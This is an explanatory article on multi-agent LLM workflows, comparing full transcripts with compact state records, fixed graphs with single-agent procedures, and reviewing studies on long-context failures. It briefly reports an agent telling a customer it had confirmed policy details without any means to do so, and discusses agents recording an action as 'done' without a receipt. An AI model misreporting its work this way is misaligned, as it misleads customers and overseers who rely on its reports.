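# How compact records of actions and state affect the reliability of multi-agent LLM workflows

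## What a multi-agent workflow is and what its agents pass on

A multi-agent workflow is a computer program that completes a task by running several AI agents in an order it wholly or partly fixes. Each agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, with its own instructions and tools. Developers build these workflows for software engineering, scientific research, office work and customer service. Because the agents share a task, each needs information about what the others have done. A workflow can give the next agent the whole conversation so far, or a short, structured record of the agents' actions and the current state of the work. This choice affects how often the task succeeds, how far mistakes spread and how much a run costs.

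Suppose a customer asks an online shop to send order 7718 to 14 Mill Lane, Leeds, instead of the address on file, and to reply by email because they can't take phone calls at work. Four agents handle the request. The lookup agent finds the order, and the policy agent checks whether the shop's rules still allow a change. The address agent then changes the address in the order system, and the report agent tells the customer.

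### Agents, tool calls and context

A language model takes in and produces text in units called tokens, which are pieces of words. Everything the model receives for one call is its context. OpenAI defines the context window as the largest number of tokens a single request can use, counting input, output and reasoning tokens.

A model generates text, so it needs a tool to change an address in a database. A tool is a function that developers have described to the model. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything itself. It emits a structured request, such as the name `change_address` with an order number and a street. Ordinary code then runs the function and adds the result to the context of the next call. This cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. The loop makes the model an agent, since Anthropic's *Effective context engineering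 for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

Nothing carries over from one call to the next except what the model learned in training. OpenAI describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless". If the first call established that the order has no shipping label yet, the second call can use that fact only if code adds it to the second call's context. Services that store conversations save developers from copying earlier turns themselves, but those turns still count as input, and OpenAI bills for them again. An agent's "memory" is therefore text that code saves and includes in later calls. Its longest form is the transcript, the full history of messages, reasoning, actions and results.

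In *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents*, Feng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) argue for using several agents because a single loop forces different kinds of work to share the limited space of one context, and makes it hard to run work in parallel or check it independently. They also claim that many tasks exceed what any single agent can organize, but this is an argument about structure and may hold less well as models improve. The saving in context is easier to see. Anthropic describes sub-agents that each use tens of thousands of tokens on a search and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. But adding a second agent creates a handoff, the point at which one agent (the sender) passes unfinished work to another (the receiver), and somebody has to decide what the sender passes on.

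### The workflow graph

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, define a workflow as

W = (V, E, Σ, κ, λ)

- V is the set of steps, or nodes.
- E is the set of edges. Each edge joins two nodes and has a kind: it may pass data, hand over control, or apply only under a condition.
- Σ is the shared state, a set of named slots called channels. Each channel has a reducer, a rule for merging what different nodes write to it.
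- κ gives each node its kind, for example agent, tool, router or human.
- λ attaches labels for behavior that the drawing does not show, such as whether an input is mandatory.

In the shop, two conditional edges leave the policy agent. One goes to the address agent if the rules allow the change, and the other goes straight to the report agent if they do not. The coordinator decides which node runs next and what context that node receives. It can be a few lines of code or another model.

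The reducer determines whether information in a channel survives an update. If a channel holds x and a node returns the update u, the new value is ρ(x, u). In LangGraph, a widely used framework for building these graphs, the default is ρ(x, u) = u, so the new value replaces the old one, as LangChain's *Graph API* documents. Suppose the shop runs a fraud check alongside the policy check and both write to a channel called `notes`. A reducer that appends keeps both notes, while the default can lose one. Chen and colleagues describe a real case in which parallel workers wrote to one `result` channel and one result silently overwrote the other.

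Researchers collected 861 reports from the issue trackers of 13 frameworks and traced 783 of them to the logic of the workflow. About three quarters of those defects can't be seen from the nodes and edges alone, because they depend on things like the merging rule. Issue trackers hold only what developers noticed and reported, so these figures don't measure how often running systems fail. Defects that are visible in the nodes and edges can be expensive too. In one incident, a checking step always sent work back to the analysis step before it, with no way out of the loop, and a run that should have cost under $50 cost $47,000.

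A workflow's design also differs from any single run of it. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) separates the reusable template from the realized graph, which is the structure a particular run uses, and from the trace, which lists the run's states, actions, observations and costs. If the policy agent refuses the change, the address agent is in the template but does no work in that run. The same survey describes an LLM node by its instructions, context, tools and model. Compact records change the context and can leave the other three unchanged.

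### How one step runs

The following pseudocode runs one node of such a graph. The store is the shared state.

```
run_step(node, store):
    state   = read(store, node.input_fields)
    context = node.instructions + node.tool_descriptions + as_text(state)

    repeat:                                    # the agent loop
        reply = call_model(node.model, context)
        if reply has no tool requests: leave the loop
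        results = run_tools(reply.requests)    # ordinary code acts here
        context = context + reply + results

    update = reply.update
    if update does not match node.schema:
        return retry_or_stop(node)

    for each field in update:
        store[field] = merge(field, store[field], update[field])

    return choose_next(node, store)
```

The variable `context` grows inside the loop and disappears when the step ends. Everything the address agent read, tried and reasoned about is lost too, unless it is in `update` or in the outside world. A workflow that passes on full transcripts would save `context` as well.

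The check in the middle uses a schema, a fixed list of fields and value types that the update must follow. Code can then catch a missing order number or a sentence in a yes-or-no field, but not a false value of the right type.

Restarts can also cause errors. LangGraph can save the state between steps but not partway through a node's function, so a node that fails halfway runs again from its beginning and may repeat its tool calls. Repeating a call that sets an address is harmless, but repeating a refund pays the customer twice. LangChain advises developers to make repeated calls safe, for instance with a key that lets the outside system recognize a repeated request.

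### The moment after the address change

The address agent has just finished. These are the last entries of the transcript, written as a log:

```
31  note     No shipping label yet. Rule 4.2 allows a change before labelling.
32  note     Updating the delivery address now.
33  request  change_address(order="7718", to="14 Mill Lane, Leeds")
34  result   error: order locked, no change made
35  note     The lock should clear in a few seconds. Trying again.
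36  request  change_address(order="7718", to="14 Mill Lane, Leeds")
37  result   ok, change_id="c-5521"
38  note     Address change complete.
```

Thirty entries come before these, among them the customer's message (entry 1) and everything the lookup agent retrieved about the order. A state record, a short structured account of what is true now, what the agents have done and what remains, could look like this:

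```
{
  "order_id": "7718",
  "order_status": "packed, no label",
  "change_allowed": true,
  "delivery_address": "14 Mill Lane, Leeds",
  "last_action": {
    "action": "change_address",
    "evidence": "rule 4.2; no label at time of change",
    "result": "done",
    "receipt": "c-5521"
  },
  "remaining": ["tell the customer"]
}
```

The part under `last_action` is an action record, which names the action, the evidence for it and the result. The receipt matters because entry 37 is evidence from the order system that the change happened, while entry 38 is only the agent's statement that it did. If the address agent had stopped after the error in entry 34 and still written `"result": "done"`, the record would look almost the same. That record would pass the check if the schema did not require a receipt.

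The record omits the failed first attempt, which the report agent probably does not need. It also omits the customer's request for email, because the schema has no field for it. A report agent that reads only this record has no reason to choose email over the telephone. A `contact` field would fix this case, but the person who writes the schema has to think of it before the customer writes in.

### Four things a sender can pass on

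The request for email makes a convenient test of what survives a handoff.

| Passed on | What the report agent reads | Is the request for email there? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full transcript | All 38 entries | Yes, in entry 1 |
| Recent part | For example, the last ten entries | No |
| Summary | A paragraph or two of free prose | If whoever wrote the summary kept it |
| State record | The named fields | Only if the schema has a field for it |

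Passing on the full transcript loses nothing, but the report agent has to find one sentence among 38 entries, or among thousands in a real task. Passing on only the most recent entries is simple and needs no extra model call, but it drops the oldest entries, where a customer's wishes tend to be.

A summary and a state record can hold the same facts, but a record is easier for code to use. Code can check a record against its schema, merge two updates to it, and change one field while leaving the rest alone. With free prose, a program would first have to work out what the text means. A summary does have room for facts nobody planned for, but Anthropic's engineers warn that overly aggressive summarizing can drop details whose importance appears only later. They advise developers to keep every relevant detail first and trim afterwards.

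Practical systems mix the four. When a conversation in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code nears the limit of its context window, the model writes a summary, then continues from that summary and the five files it opened most recently. Whatever the agents pass on, they can send it to one another as messages or keep it in a shared store that all of them can read and update.

### Where these designs come from

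The shared store is much older than language models. Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system developed between 1971 and 1976, was the first "blackboard" system, according to *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986). Each of its modules covered one kind of knowledge, such as phonetics or syntax. In *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving* (1975), Erman and Lesser assumed that every module would be incomplete and make errors, and they wanted other modules to correct each error as soon as possible to limit its consequences. The modules communicated only by writing and changing hypotheses in a global data structure, the blackboard, which held the current state of the whole system. All hypotheses had the same fixed set of attributes, much as a schema requires today, and a module became active when the blackboard matched its specified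 pattern. LLM developers have since revived the design. In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), agents have no private memory and communicate only through a blackboard, with one agent to criticize errors and another to resolve contradictions.

Two systems from August 2023 took opposite approaches to what LLM agents should exchange. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) treated a workflow as a conversation in which each agent builds its context from the messages it sends and receives. In a group chat, a manager picks the next speaker and broadcasts the reply to the other agents. Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, objected that free conversation distorts information, as in the telephone game. They simulated a software company with five roles, each of which had to produce documents in a set format. The documents went into a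 shared pool, and agents took only what concerned their role. MetaGPT solved 85.9% and 87.7% of the problems in two standard programming tests. The documents do not explain the whole result, because MetaGPT also ran its own code and repaired the errors, which added 5.4 percentage points on the second test. Later frameworks also made the order of steps explicit. StateFlow (2024) modeled a task as a state machine, a fixed set of stages with rules for moving between them, and LangGraph generalized this to graphs whose nodes read and update a typed shared state.

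### Success, spread of errors and cost

Task success is the share of tasks that end correctly, for example with the right address on the right order and a true answer for the customer. An average can hide inconsistency, so some experiments report Pass^3, the share of tasks that a system completes correctly in each of three runs. If the runs are independent, a workflow that succeeds on a task 90% of the time has about a 73% chance (0.9³) of succeeding in all three.

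Errors spread when one agent's mistake misleads later agents. If the lookup agent writes "no label" for a parcel that has already left, the policy agent approves a change it should refuse, the address agent tries to make the change, and the report agent may promise the customer a delivery that will not come. Yue and colleagues express the aim of workflow design as maximizing task quality minus a weighted cost. That formula has no separate term for the spread of errors, and a false entry that happens to do no harm in one run leaves the score unchanged. Spread therefore needs to be measured separately, for instance by planting an error and counting the later steps that repeat it.

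Cost covers tokens, money and time. A shorter context uses fewer tokens per call but doesn't always reduce the bill proportionally. Many providers offer prompt caching, a discount on input tokens that repeat the beginning of an earlier call unchanged. If a transcript only grows at its end, the discount can apply to nearly everything it repeats, but a change near the beginning of a record removes the discount from that point on.

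## Who chooses the next step

The pseudocode for one step of a workflow ends with a call to `choose_next`. When the shop's policy agent has finished with order 7718, this call determines whether the case goes to the address agent or straight to the report agent. Developers disagree about how the call should make that choice, and three arrangements are common.

```
# 1. Code follows a fixed graph
if store["change_allowed"]: next = "address agent"
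else:                       next = "report agent"

# 2. A model picks the next node
next = call_model("Which step should run now?", list_of_nodes, state)

# 3. One model holds the whole procedure and orders its own steps
reply = call_model(whole_procedure + transcript)
```

When code follows a fixed graph, a model still judges whether the rules allow the change, but the code determines the next step. When a model picks the next node, it can send the case to any node on the list, including back to the lookup agent. In the last arrangement, a single agent reads all of the shop's rules and keeps its own transcript, so there are no handoffs and no need to write records for another agent. If this works as well as the other arrangements, there is much less reason to use compact records.

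Two studies from 2026 compared these arrangements and came to opposite conclusions.

### STAGE: code follows a reviewed graph

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, describe a system that the bank BMO is testing in an internal pilot. Their principle is that "the LLM owns local meaning while code owns control". The graph exists before the first case arrives, and building it takes four steps:

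1. A language model splits the written policy into segments and extracts the individual rules, the actions and the routing between them.
2. It groups related rules into nodes. Each node gets only the rules for its own task, the tools it needs and a schema for its result. The same step lays out the shared memory.
3. Code checks the graph for schema errors, gaps in its coverage of the policy and faulty connections.
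4. People review the graph, approve it and freeze it.

At run time the coordinator is ordinary code, and each step runs much as in the pseudocode. The node's agent starts from its instructions and a snapshot of the shared memory. It returns a typed result with its findings, the evidence for them and any updates to the memory. If the result is valid, the coordinator follows the edge for the declared outcome. In the shop, the policy agent would see the rules on address changes but not those on refunds, and it could return only "allowed" or "not allowed".

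The next node therefore reads a state record instead of the previous node's transcript. The evaluation compared this design with a single agent that had the same model, the complete policy and the same agent software. It covered three public workflows with four models (Gemma 4 26B, Amazon Nova 2 Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna) and two of the bank's own workflows with the same models except Gemma. Pass^3 was higher than the single agent's in all 18 pairs of workflow and model, by 7.5 to 66 percentage points.

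| Workflow | Nodes | Pass^3, single agent | Pass^3, STAGE | STAGE's cost per case as a multiple of the single agent's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Referral Abuse | 6 | 73.0–88.0% | 88.5–95.5% | 1.3–14.0 |
| Retail | 5 | 27.5–60.0% | 65.0–72.5% | 0.8–5.3 |
| Telecom | 13 | 25.0–32.5% | 57.5–92.5% | 1.0–7.1 |
| Smart Dispute (bank) | 26 | 24.0–54.0% | 70.0–96.0% | 0.8–5.8 |
| Paystub Fraud Detection (bank) | 25 | 17.6–27.5% | 62.7–82.4% | 4.4–7.7 |

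The ranges are across models. STAGE cost more in 16 of the 18 pairs, although even the most expensive case averaged under $0.40. Every node must write out its findings and evidence, and every invalid result triggers a retry, so a model that often fails to follow the schema becomes expensive. In every workflow, Haiku cost at least five times as much under STAGE as it did alone.

### What the graph contributes, and what the short context contributes

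STAGE changes several things at once, so Luo and colleagues ran two ablations, each removing only one component. Both kept STAGE's graph. In one, every node received the complete policy. In the other, each node kept its short context, but the model chose which node ran next.

| Pass^3 | Single agent | Graph, full policy at every node | Graph, model routes | STAGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
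| Telecom, GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.5% | 70.0% | 45.0% | 92.5% |
| Telecom, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 72.5% |
| Smart Dispute, GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.0% | 64.0% | 84.0% | 96.0% |
| Smart Dispute, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.0% | 16.0% | 34.0% | 90.0% |

Giving every node the full policy lowered scores by 22.5 to 74 points, and letting the model choose the next step lowered them by 12 to 56. For Haiku, a graph whose nodes all had the full policy did no better than a single agent with no graph, and it did worse on Smart Dispute. So the graph helped Haiku because the model had less to read at each step, not because the steps were in order. Luna gained from the graph even with the full policy, by 37.5 points on Telecom and 10 on Smart Dispute.

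The routing ablation is rather harsh because it let the model jump to any node in the graph, including nodes that the policy doesn't permit as successors. Letting the model choose only among the permitted edges might have lost much less performance.

Luo and colleagues also sorted the Smart Dispute cases by the number of operations the policy requires. Coverage is the share of required operations that succeed after all their direct prerequisites have succeeded. Strict success requires full coverage, the correct final outcome and no attempt at a forbidden action. On the longest procedures, the single agents covered 45.6% to 70.2% of the operations and never achieved strict success. STAGE covered 88.7% to 98.3% and achieved strict success in 70.2% to 91.2% of runs, though all three models did worse on long procedures than on short ones.

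The single agents still reached the correct outcome on those long procedures, without attempting anything forbidden, in 71.9% to 77.2% of runs, but they skipped required steps. Haiku's rate over all Smart Dispute cases was only 34.7%, so most of its wrong outcomes came from the shorter procedures. On long procedures, then, the graph mainly improved completeness. This matters to a bank that must prove it made every check, though a customer who only wants the right refund might not notice the difference.

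These results have several limitations. The team chose the models for their low price. The two workflows with the largest gains are private, as are the prompts and code that build the graphs, so outsiders can't reproduce those results. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model than any of those tested, generated the graphs, and people then reviewed them. The single agent got only the raw policy, so some of STAGE's advantage may come from Opus's interpretation of the policy. Nobody has measured how much work the graphs took to write or will take to maintain. The system also assumes that the graph is right, so if the graph misstates the policy, the coordinator will enforce the mistake in every case.

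### The case for one model with the whole procedure

Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, argue that the orchestration graph is itself the problem. They wrote flowcharts for three customer-service procedures: travel booking (14 nodes), Zoom technical support (14 nodes) and insurance claims (55 nodes). Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled 200 simulated conversations per procedure in each of two conditions. In one, LangGraph inserted the current node's instructions into the model's context, and an extra model call at every decision point chose the edge to follow. In the other, the model received the entire flowchart as text and ran the conversation itself. Another copy of Claude Sonnet played the customer.

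A model judge, again Claude Sonnet, scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on task success, accuracy, consistency, handling of surprises and naturalness. The single model with the whole flowchart scored higher in all 15 comparisons. If a task-success score of 3 or lower counts as a failure, the graph failed in 24% of travel conversations, 9% of Zoom conversations and 17% of insurance conversations, compared with 11.5%, 0.5% and 5% for the single model.

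Claude had judged conversations produced by Claude, which could have biased the scores, so Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score all 1,200 conversations again. GPT-4.1's scores significantly favored the single model in 11 of the 15 comparisons and the graph in none. The single model's advantage in naturalness almost disappeared, but its advantages in task success, accuracy and consistency remained in all three procedures. Its conversations cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much as the graph's because every call included the flowchart. With STAGE, the cost difference usually went the other way.

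The averages seem solid for what they measure, but the explanation for them is weaker. Dennis and colleagues say that the graph fragments the model's reasoning, and they illustrate this with paired conversations. In the travel example, the agent under LangGraph treats €2,600 as the budget for the whole group, which they attribute to information lost between nodes. But the simulated customer had first called it the total and only later said it was per person. In the Zoom example, both agents suggest checking the same microphone permission. One simulated customer finds it switched off, which solves the problem, and the other reports that it is already on. These pairs differ because the simulated customers behaved differently. Such differences should even out over 200 conversations, so they don't undermine the averages, but the examples don't show why the graph did worse.

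### Why the two studies disagree

Both groups suggest that model strength matters. Dennis and colleagues expect that less capable models may still benefit from a graph, and Luo and colleagues suspect that the full policy overwhelms their economical models. The ablations support this only in part. With free routing on Smart Dispute, Luna lost 12 points and Haiku lost 56, which is consistent with the stronger model needing less help. On Telecom, the losses were nearly equal, at 47.5 points for Luna and 52.5 for Haiku.

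Garigipati, Ayan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Machines*, offer some evidence from telephone networks. They had four models assign an internet address to a device, which took three tool calls in a fixed order. In three setups the model made the calls itself, and in the fourth a single tool ran the whole sequence in code. The coded version was the fastest and had the fewest errors, but most of the errors came from one model with only 0.8 billion parameters. The three larger models were consistently good at following the steps themselves, which suggests that a competent model hardly needs the code for a short procedure.

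Luo and colleagues had Opus 4.8 write the graphs, but they didn't test it as the single agent with the full policy, which would have settled the matter.

Task depth, measured by node count, doesn't explain the disagreement. The insurance flowchart has more than twice as many nodes as any STAGE graph, and the single model still did better. Retail has only five nodes, and STAGE still gained 10 to 45 points. But a conversation node may be much easier for a model to handle than a node that calls tools. The whole insurance procedure takes up about 4,000 tokens, and the single model needed an average of ten calls per conversation, with no tool results to track. When Garigipati and colleagues tested procedures of up to 50 tool calls, drawn from a pool of 100 tools, every model became less reliable as the procedure grew. Models may therefore need outside control for long chains of actions, even if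 they don't need it for long conversations.

Scoring probably matters more than either. The agents in the in-context study had no tools, so there was no database to check for wrong bookings. The judge gave full marks for task success when the agent moved through the stages and reached a clear end. In one insurance conversation with a perfect score, the agent told the customer that it had confirmed their policy details, although it had no system for looking them up. STAGE's evaluators would have checked for a successful lookup. An agent can also reach the right end while leaving out much of the required work, as in the long Smart Dispute cases.

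The two graphs also differed in how they recorded state and chose the next step. The LangGraph version kept the conversation, the current node and some metrics, but it had no field for which phases were complete or what the customer had already provided. In the published insurance example, it loops and asks the customer for information he has already given. STAGE stores such facts as variables, and the node that did the work declares the outcome that determines the next edge. Dennis and colleagues plausibly expect any system that routes by extra model calls to fail in the same ways, but STAGE's coordinator makes no such calls. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against graphs without a state record than against graphs in general.

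For conversations without tools, I expect a capable model with the whole procedure in its context to be the better choice, and anyone building a graph should have to show that the graph does better. Where agents act on outside systems and every required step matters, STAGE is the better evidence, though so far only for cheap models.

### What a fixed graph cannot express

Suppose the customer asks the shop to send half of order 7718 to Leeds and the other half to the old address. The graph has no node for splitting an order. Fixed graphs can contain branches, loops and retries, but somebody has to write them in advance. Yue and colleagues warn that a frozen template becomes brittle when cases or tools change, or when an unplanned branch turns up. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) gives a more practical reason for preferring a self-directing agent: people who don't program can read and edit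 instructions in plain language, whereas changing a graph means changing code.

One response is to decide the graph at run time. Yue and colleagues distinguish three degrees of freedom:

- **Select:** the system switches parts of a large prepared graph on or off for each case. This is cheap and keeps the graph valid, but it can't supply a check or a tool that the large graph lacks.
- **Generate:** the system builds a new graph for each case before work begins.
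- **Edit:** the system changes the graph while it runs, for instance by adding a check after a failure.

More freedom makes validation, stopping and budget control harder. According to the same survey, a fixed graph is often sufficient when there are few possible operations, the work is repetitive and there is a reliable way to tell good graphs from bad ones. Address changes and card disputes fit that description fairly well.

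Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphFlow*, generate a graph for each task out of known parts. They first merge many existing workflows into one large graph, in which each node is a basic operation and each edge is a permitted dependency. When a task arrives, the system adds a node for the task and connects it to every operation. A neural network then computes a vector for each node that reflects its function, its neighbors and the task. For a permitted edge from operation i to operation j, a second network computes the score

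s(i, j) = MLP(h_i, h_j, h_task)

where the h terms are the vectors and MLP is a small neural network. The score lies between 0 and 1 and estimates how likely it is that this edge belongs in the workflow. Starting from the task node, the system adds the highest-scoring valid edges until it has a connected workflow.

GraphFlow beat earlier methods by an average of 4.95 points across five tests of mathematics, question answering and programming, using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On one programming test, Qwen-2.5-7B solved 69.2% of the problems alone, 78.1% with a workflow graph that AFlow found in advance, and 86.2% with GraphFlow. But the models are small, and the tests are self-contained problems that don't require following company policy or risk damaging an outside system. GraphFlow also can't split the shop's order unless an earlier workflow contained an operation for splitting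 orders.

*DynaFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction by letting a main agent write a JavaScript program that creates sub-agents, sets their order and specifies what each receives. After the program runs, the main agent gets back its results and a trace, and can then answer or write another program. Without additional training, Qwen3.5-27B was less accurate on five of six benchmarks when it had to write a workflow first than when it answered directly. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, its accuracy fell from 93.3% to 76.7%. The exception was a question-answering benchmark on which the model could search the web only when using a workflow.

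Training reversed the result. The main agent trained first on 2,257 workflows written by a stronger model, then on a subset of 712 in which a model judge found no defects. Some of the defects the judge checked for concern handoffs: missing context, information lost in transfer, and made-up text in place of an earlier agent's output. Overall accuracy with compulsory workflows rose from 75.9% to 88.1%, with the sub-agents unchanged. Most of the gain came from the first round of training, and the effect of the selection is uncertain because no control group trained on 712 random examples. When the trained agent could choose whether to use a workflow, it answered 47% of the questions without one, and its overall accuracy was almost the same, at 87.9%.

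A model can generate a graph without controlling its execution. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for personal assistants in which a model writes a graph of subtasks with explicit dependencies and a deterministic scheduler runs it. The design is meant to avoid what the paper calls pseudo-orchestration, in which a supposed coordinator does most of the reasoning itself and never produces a plan that anyone could check.

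If the graph changes during a run, after the address agent has finished, the system must still match the record of that agent's work to the right step. In *SEPM* (2026), a failed check leads to either a retry or a revised plan. Unchanged steps keep their identifiers, new steps get new ones, and a retry adds another execution record to the same step. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) converts four workflow notations into the same kind of graph before running it, and reports that the choice of notation still affects whether a model's output parses, whether its structure is valid and how well it performs.

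### Finding defects before the graph runs

One clear advantage of a graph that exists before the run is that a program can inspect it. Chen and colleagues, who collected the 783 workflow defects from issue trackers, sorted them into six classes and built an analyzer called APSIS to find them. APSIS translates code from six frameworks into a common graph with behavior labels and searches that graph for twelve patterns.

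| Class of defect | What it could look like in the shop |
| --- | --- |
| Stalled or runaway workflow | The report agent waits for an input that no step produces |
| Broken data handoff | The lookup agent sends a type of result that the policy agent doesn't accept |
| Misrouted dispatch | The policy agent routes to "adress agent", which doesn't exist |
| Corrupted shared state | The fraud check and the policy check overwrite each other's notes |
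| Unwired subflow | A nested refund workflow never receives the order number |
| Role or interrupt violation | A person has to approve the change before any agent has proposed one |

The test set contained 135 defective workflows and their repaired versions. APSIS found 84% of the defects, and 91% of its warnings were correct. It took a median of 0.7 seconds per workflow. The frameworks' own validators accepted all 135 defective workflows. Language models acting as reviewers found 77% to 88% of the defects, but they also flagged 49% to 67% of the repaired versions, which makes them hard to use as a gate. Without the behavior labels, APSIS found only half of the defects.

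It also found 36 previously unknown defects in real open-source projects. The maintainers confirmed all of them and had fixed 33 by publication. An example in NVIDIA's agent toolkit lacked a merging rule, which caused problems only when a batch was large enough for parallel writes to collide. In LangChain's code for creating agents, a router could return the name of a step missing from its list of destinations, which crashed the program.

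These checks work best on fixed graphs. When APSIS can't determine an edge in advance, it treats the edge as unsafe, so a workflow that creates its connections at run time would trigger many warnings. Each check takes 0.7 seconds, so a system could perhaps inspect each generated graph just before running it, but Chen and colleagues didn't test that.

APSIS looks for structural errors in the graph but has no access to the policy the graph is supposed to implement. If the shop's rules forbid address changes after packing but the graph allows them until labelling, the shop will send parcels it should have held back. This can happen even when every node is reachable, every type matches and every loop ends. To catch such errors, STAGE relies on the coverage check and on the people who review the graph before it is frozen.

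## Why long transcripts make agents less reliable

In the STAGE ablations, Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse when every node received the full policy, even though it contained everything in the short version. Transcripts could do similar damage, since they grow with every step. Researchers have proposed four causes, and a different test isolates each one.

| Proposed cause | In the shop's transcript | Test that isolates it |
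| --- | --- | --- |
| The relevant fact is hard to find | The request for email is one sentence in entry 1 | Ask the model to copy out the facts it needs |
| Length lowers accuracy by itself | The report agent reads 38 entries instead of a few fields | Add blank text and keep the facts easy to find |
| Outdated facts compete with current ones | Entry 34 reports a locked order, entry 37 a successful change | Compare equally long inputs with and without replaced values |
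| The model's own mistakes lead to more mistakes | An agent has misread the shipping status and reads its own wrong note later | Plant wrong answers in the history and vary their number |

### Finding a fact and using it

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, separated the first two causes. They inserted unrelated essays between the facts and the question in short mathematics, general-knowledge and programming problems. In one test the model had to copy out the facts and the question word for word, and in another it had to solve the problem. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, about as many as with short inputs, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%.

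The essays might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with spaces, and then masked the filler so that the model couldn't read it. The masked version differed from the short problem only in the distance between the facts and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama still lost 19.6 points on school mathematics and 50 points on adding three numbers from a list. When the spaces came before the facts, leaving the facts right beside the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20%.

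One remedy, which resembles a state record, is to have the model first copy out the relevant facts and then answer from that copy without the long input. On school mathematics with 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%.

Larger commercial models lost less. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no errors on the addition task with 30,000 spaces. A Claude model lost 67.6 points on general knowledge, but its published results on two unrelated tasks are identical to the decimal, which suggests a copying error. All of these models are now old.

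Errors also seem harder to find in long agent transcripts. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models judged individual steps of recorded agent runs. On the longest quarter of runs, they were 3.8 to 13.49 points less accurate and 10.79 to 21.67 points worse at locating the first error. Long runs may contain subtler errors, so length isn't necessarily the reason.

### Old values that compete with the current one

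If a customer changes the delivery address three times, the transcript contains four addresses, and only the last is current. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to 46 items and asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, and many of the wrong answers were earlier values of the same item. Notes that marked the old values as outdated barely helped.

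They also kept the stream fixed and varied only how many items the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly perfect with two items and below 5% with 46. This rules out input length as the cause, but reporting 46 values is also more work than reporting two.

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a cleaner control in *When Context Changes*, redirecting the earlier updates to a different record. The text was about as long and contained as many values, but none of them replaced the value in question. GPT-4o answered all 36 of these questions correctly. When 256 old values belonged to the queried record, it answered four correctly and gave an outdated value for the other 32.

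The current value had not disappeared from the model. When Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value, a simple classifier reading its internal state still assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8%. The researchers explain the error with a simplified model that has one layer of attention, the mechanism that weights earlier tokens when a model produces the next one. If only the k old values and the current value compete, the probability of copying the current one is

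P(current) = e^(s_c/T) / (e^(s_c/T) + Σ e^(s_j/T))

where s_c is the attention score of the current value, the sum runs over the scores s_j of the old values, and T is a constant. Suppose the term for the current address is twice as large as the term for each old address. With one old address, the current one wins with probability 2/3. With four, the probability is 2/(2 + 4), or 1/3, although the current address is still the best single match.

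Adding a correct reminder to the transcript doesn't always solve this. When Guo and colleagues repeated the current value just before the question, Qwen2.5-14B's score rose from 40.5% to 98.5%, but Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 41.7% to 65.4%. For some models, then, replacing the history with a state record may work better than adding the record to it.

Studies disagree about which old values interfere most with recall. In *When Context Changes*, wrong answers tended to be recent old values, while Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, report that models wrongly returned the earliest ones. In all 39 models they tested, earlier values disrupted recall of later ones more than later values disrupted recall of earlier ones.

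### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. Every turn named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers to make a chosen share of them wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, so an earlier error did not automatically make later turns wrong.

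When the history is fully corrected, any loss of accuracy by turn 100 comes from length. Any further loss as the share of planted errors rises comes from what the researchers call self-conditioning, in which a model that reads its own mistakes makes more of them. The researchers found both effects. Self-conditioning may occur because models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and another wrong answer is more likely after many wrong answers. Asking the models to check their own answers didn't fully eliminate self-conditioning, but removing the earlier turns reduced it.

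Records of real agent runs fit this pattern. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software agents got a step wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% after a correct one. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, the rates were 58.1% and 5.3%. These are correlations and may have other causes. A hard task can produce several wrong steps in a row, and a wrong step can leave behind a broken file that makes the next one fail.

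Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested how keeping a model's earlier replies, right or wrong, affects its performance. Models received 48 mathematics problems piece by piece and saw either the user's messages alone or those messages with their own earlier replies. Keeping the replies lowered GPT-4o-mini's final success rate from 89.6% to 68.8% and Mistral-7B's from 35.4% to 6.3%. Llama-4 Scout's rate fell from 95.8% to 85.4%, but this drop was not statistically significant. The replies also lengthened the input, so mistakes in them may not explain the whole decline.

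### What reasoning models have fixed

At least two of these effects are weaker in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In the running-total task, Qwen3 models with reasoning on were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all correct or all wrong. With 256 old values, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 questions correctly, and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 34 right.

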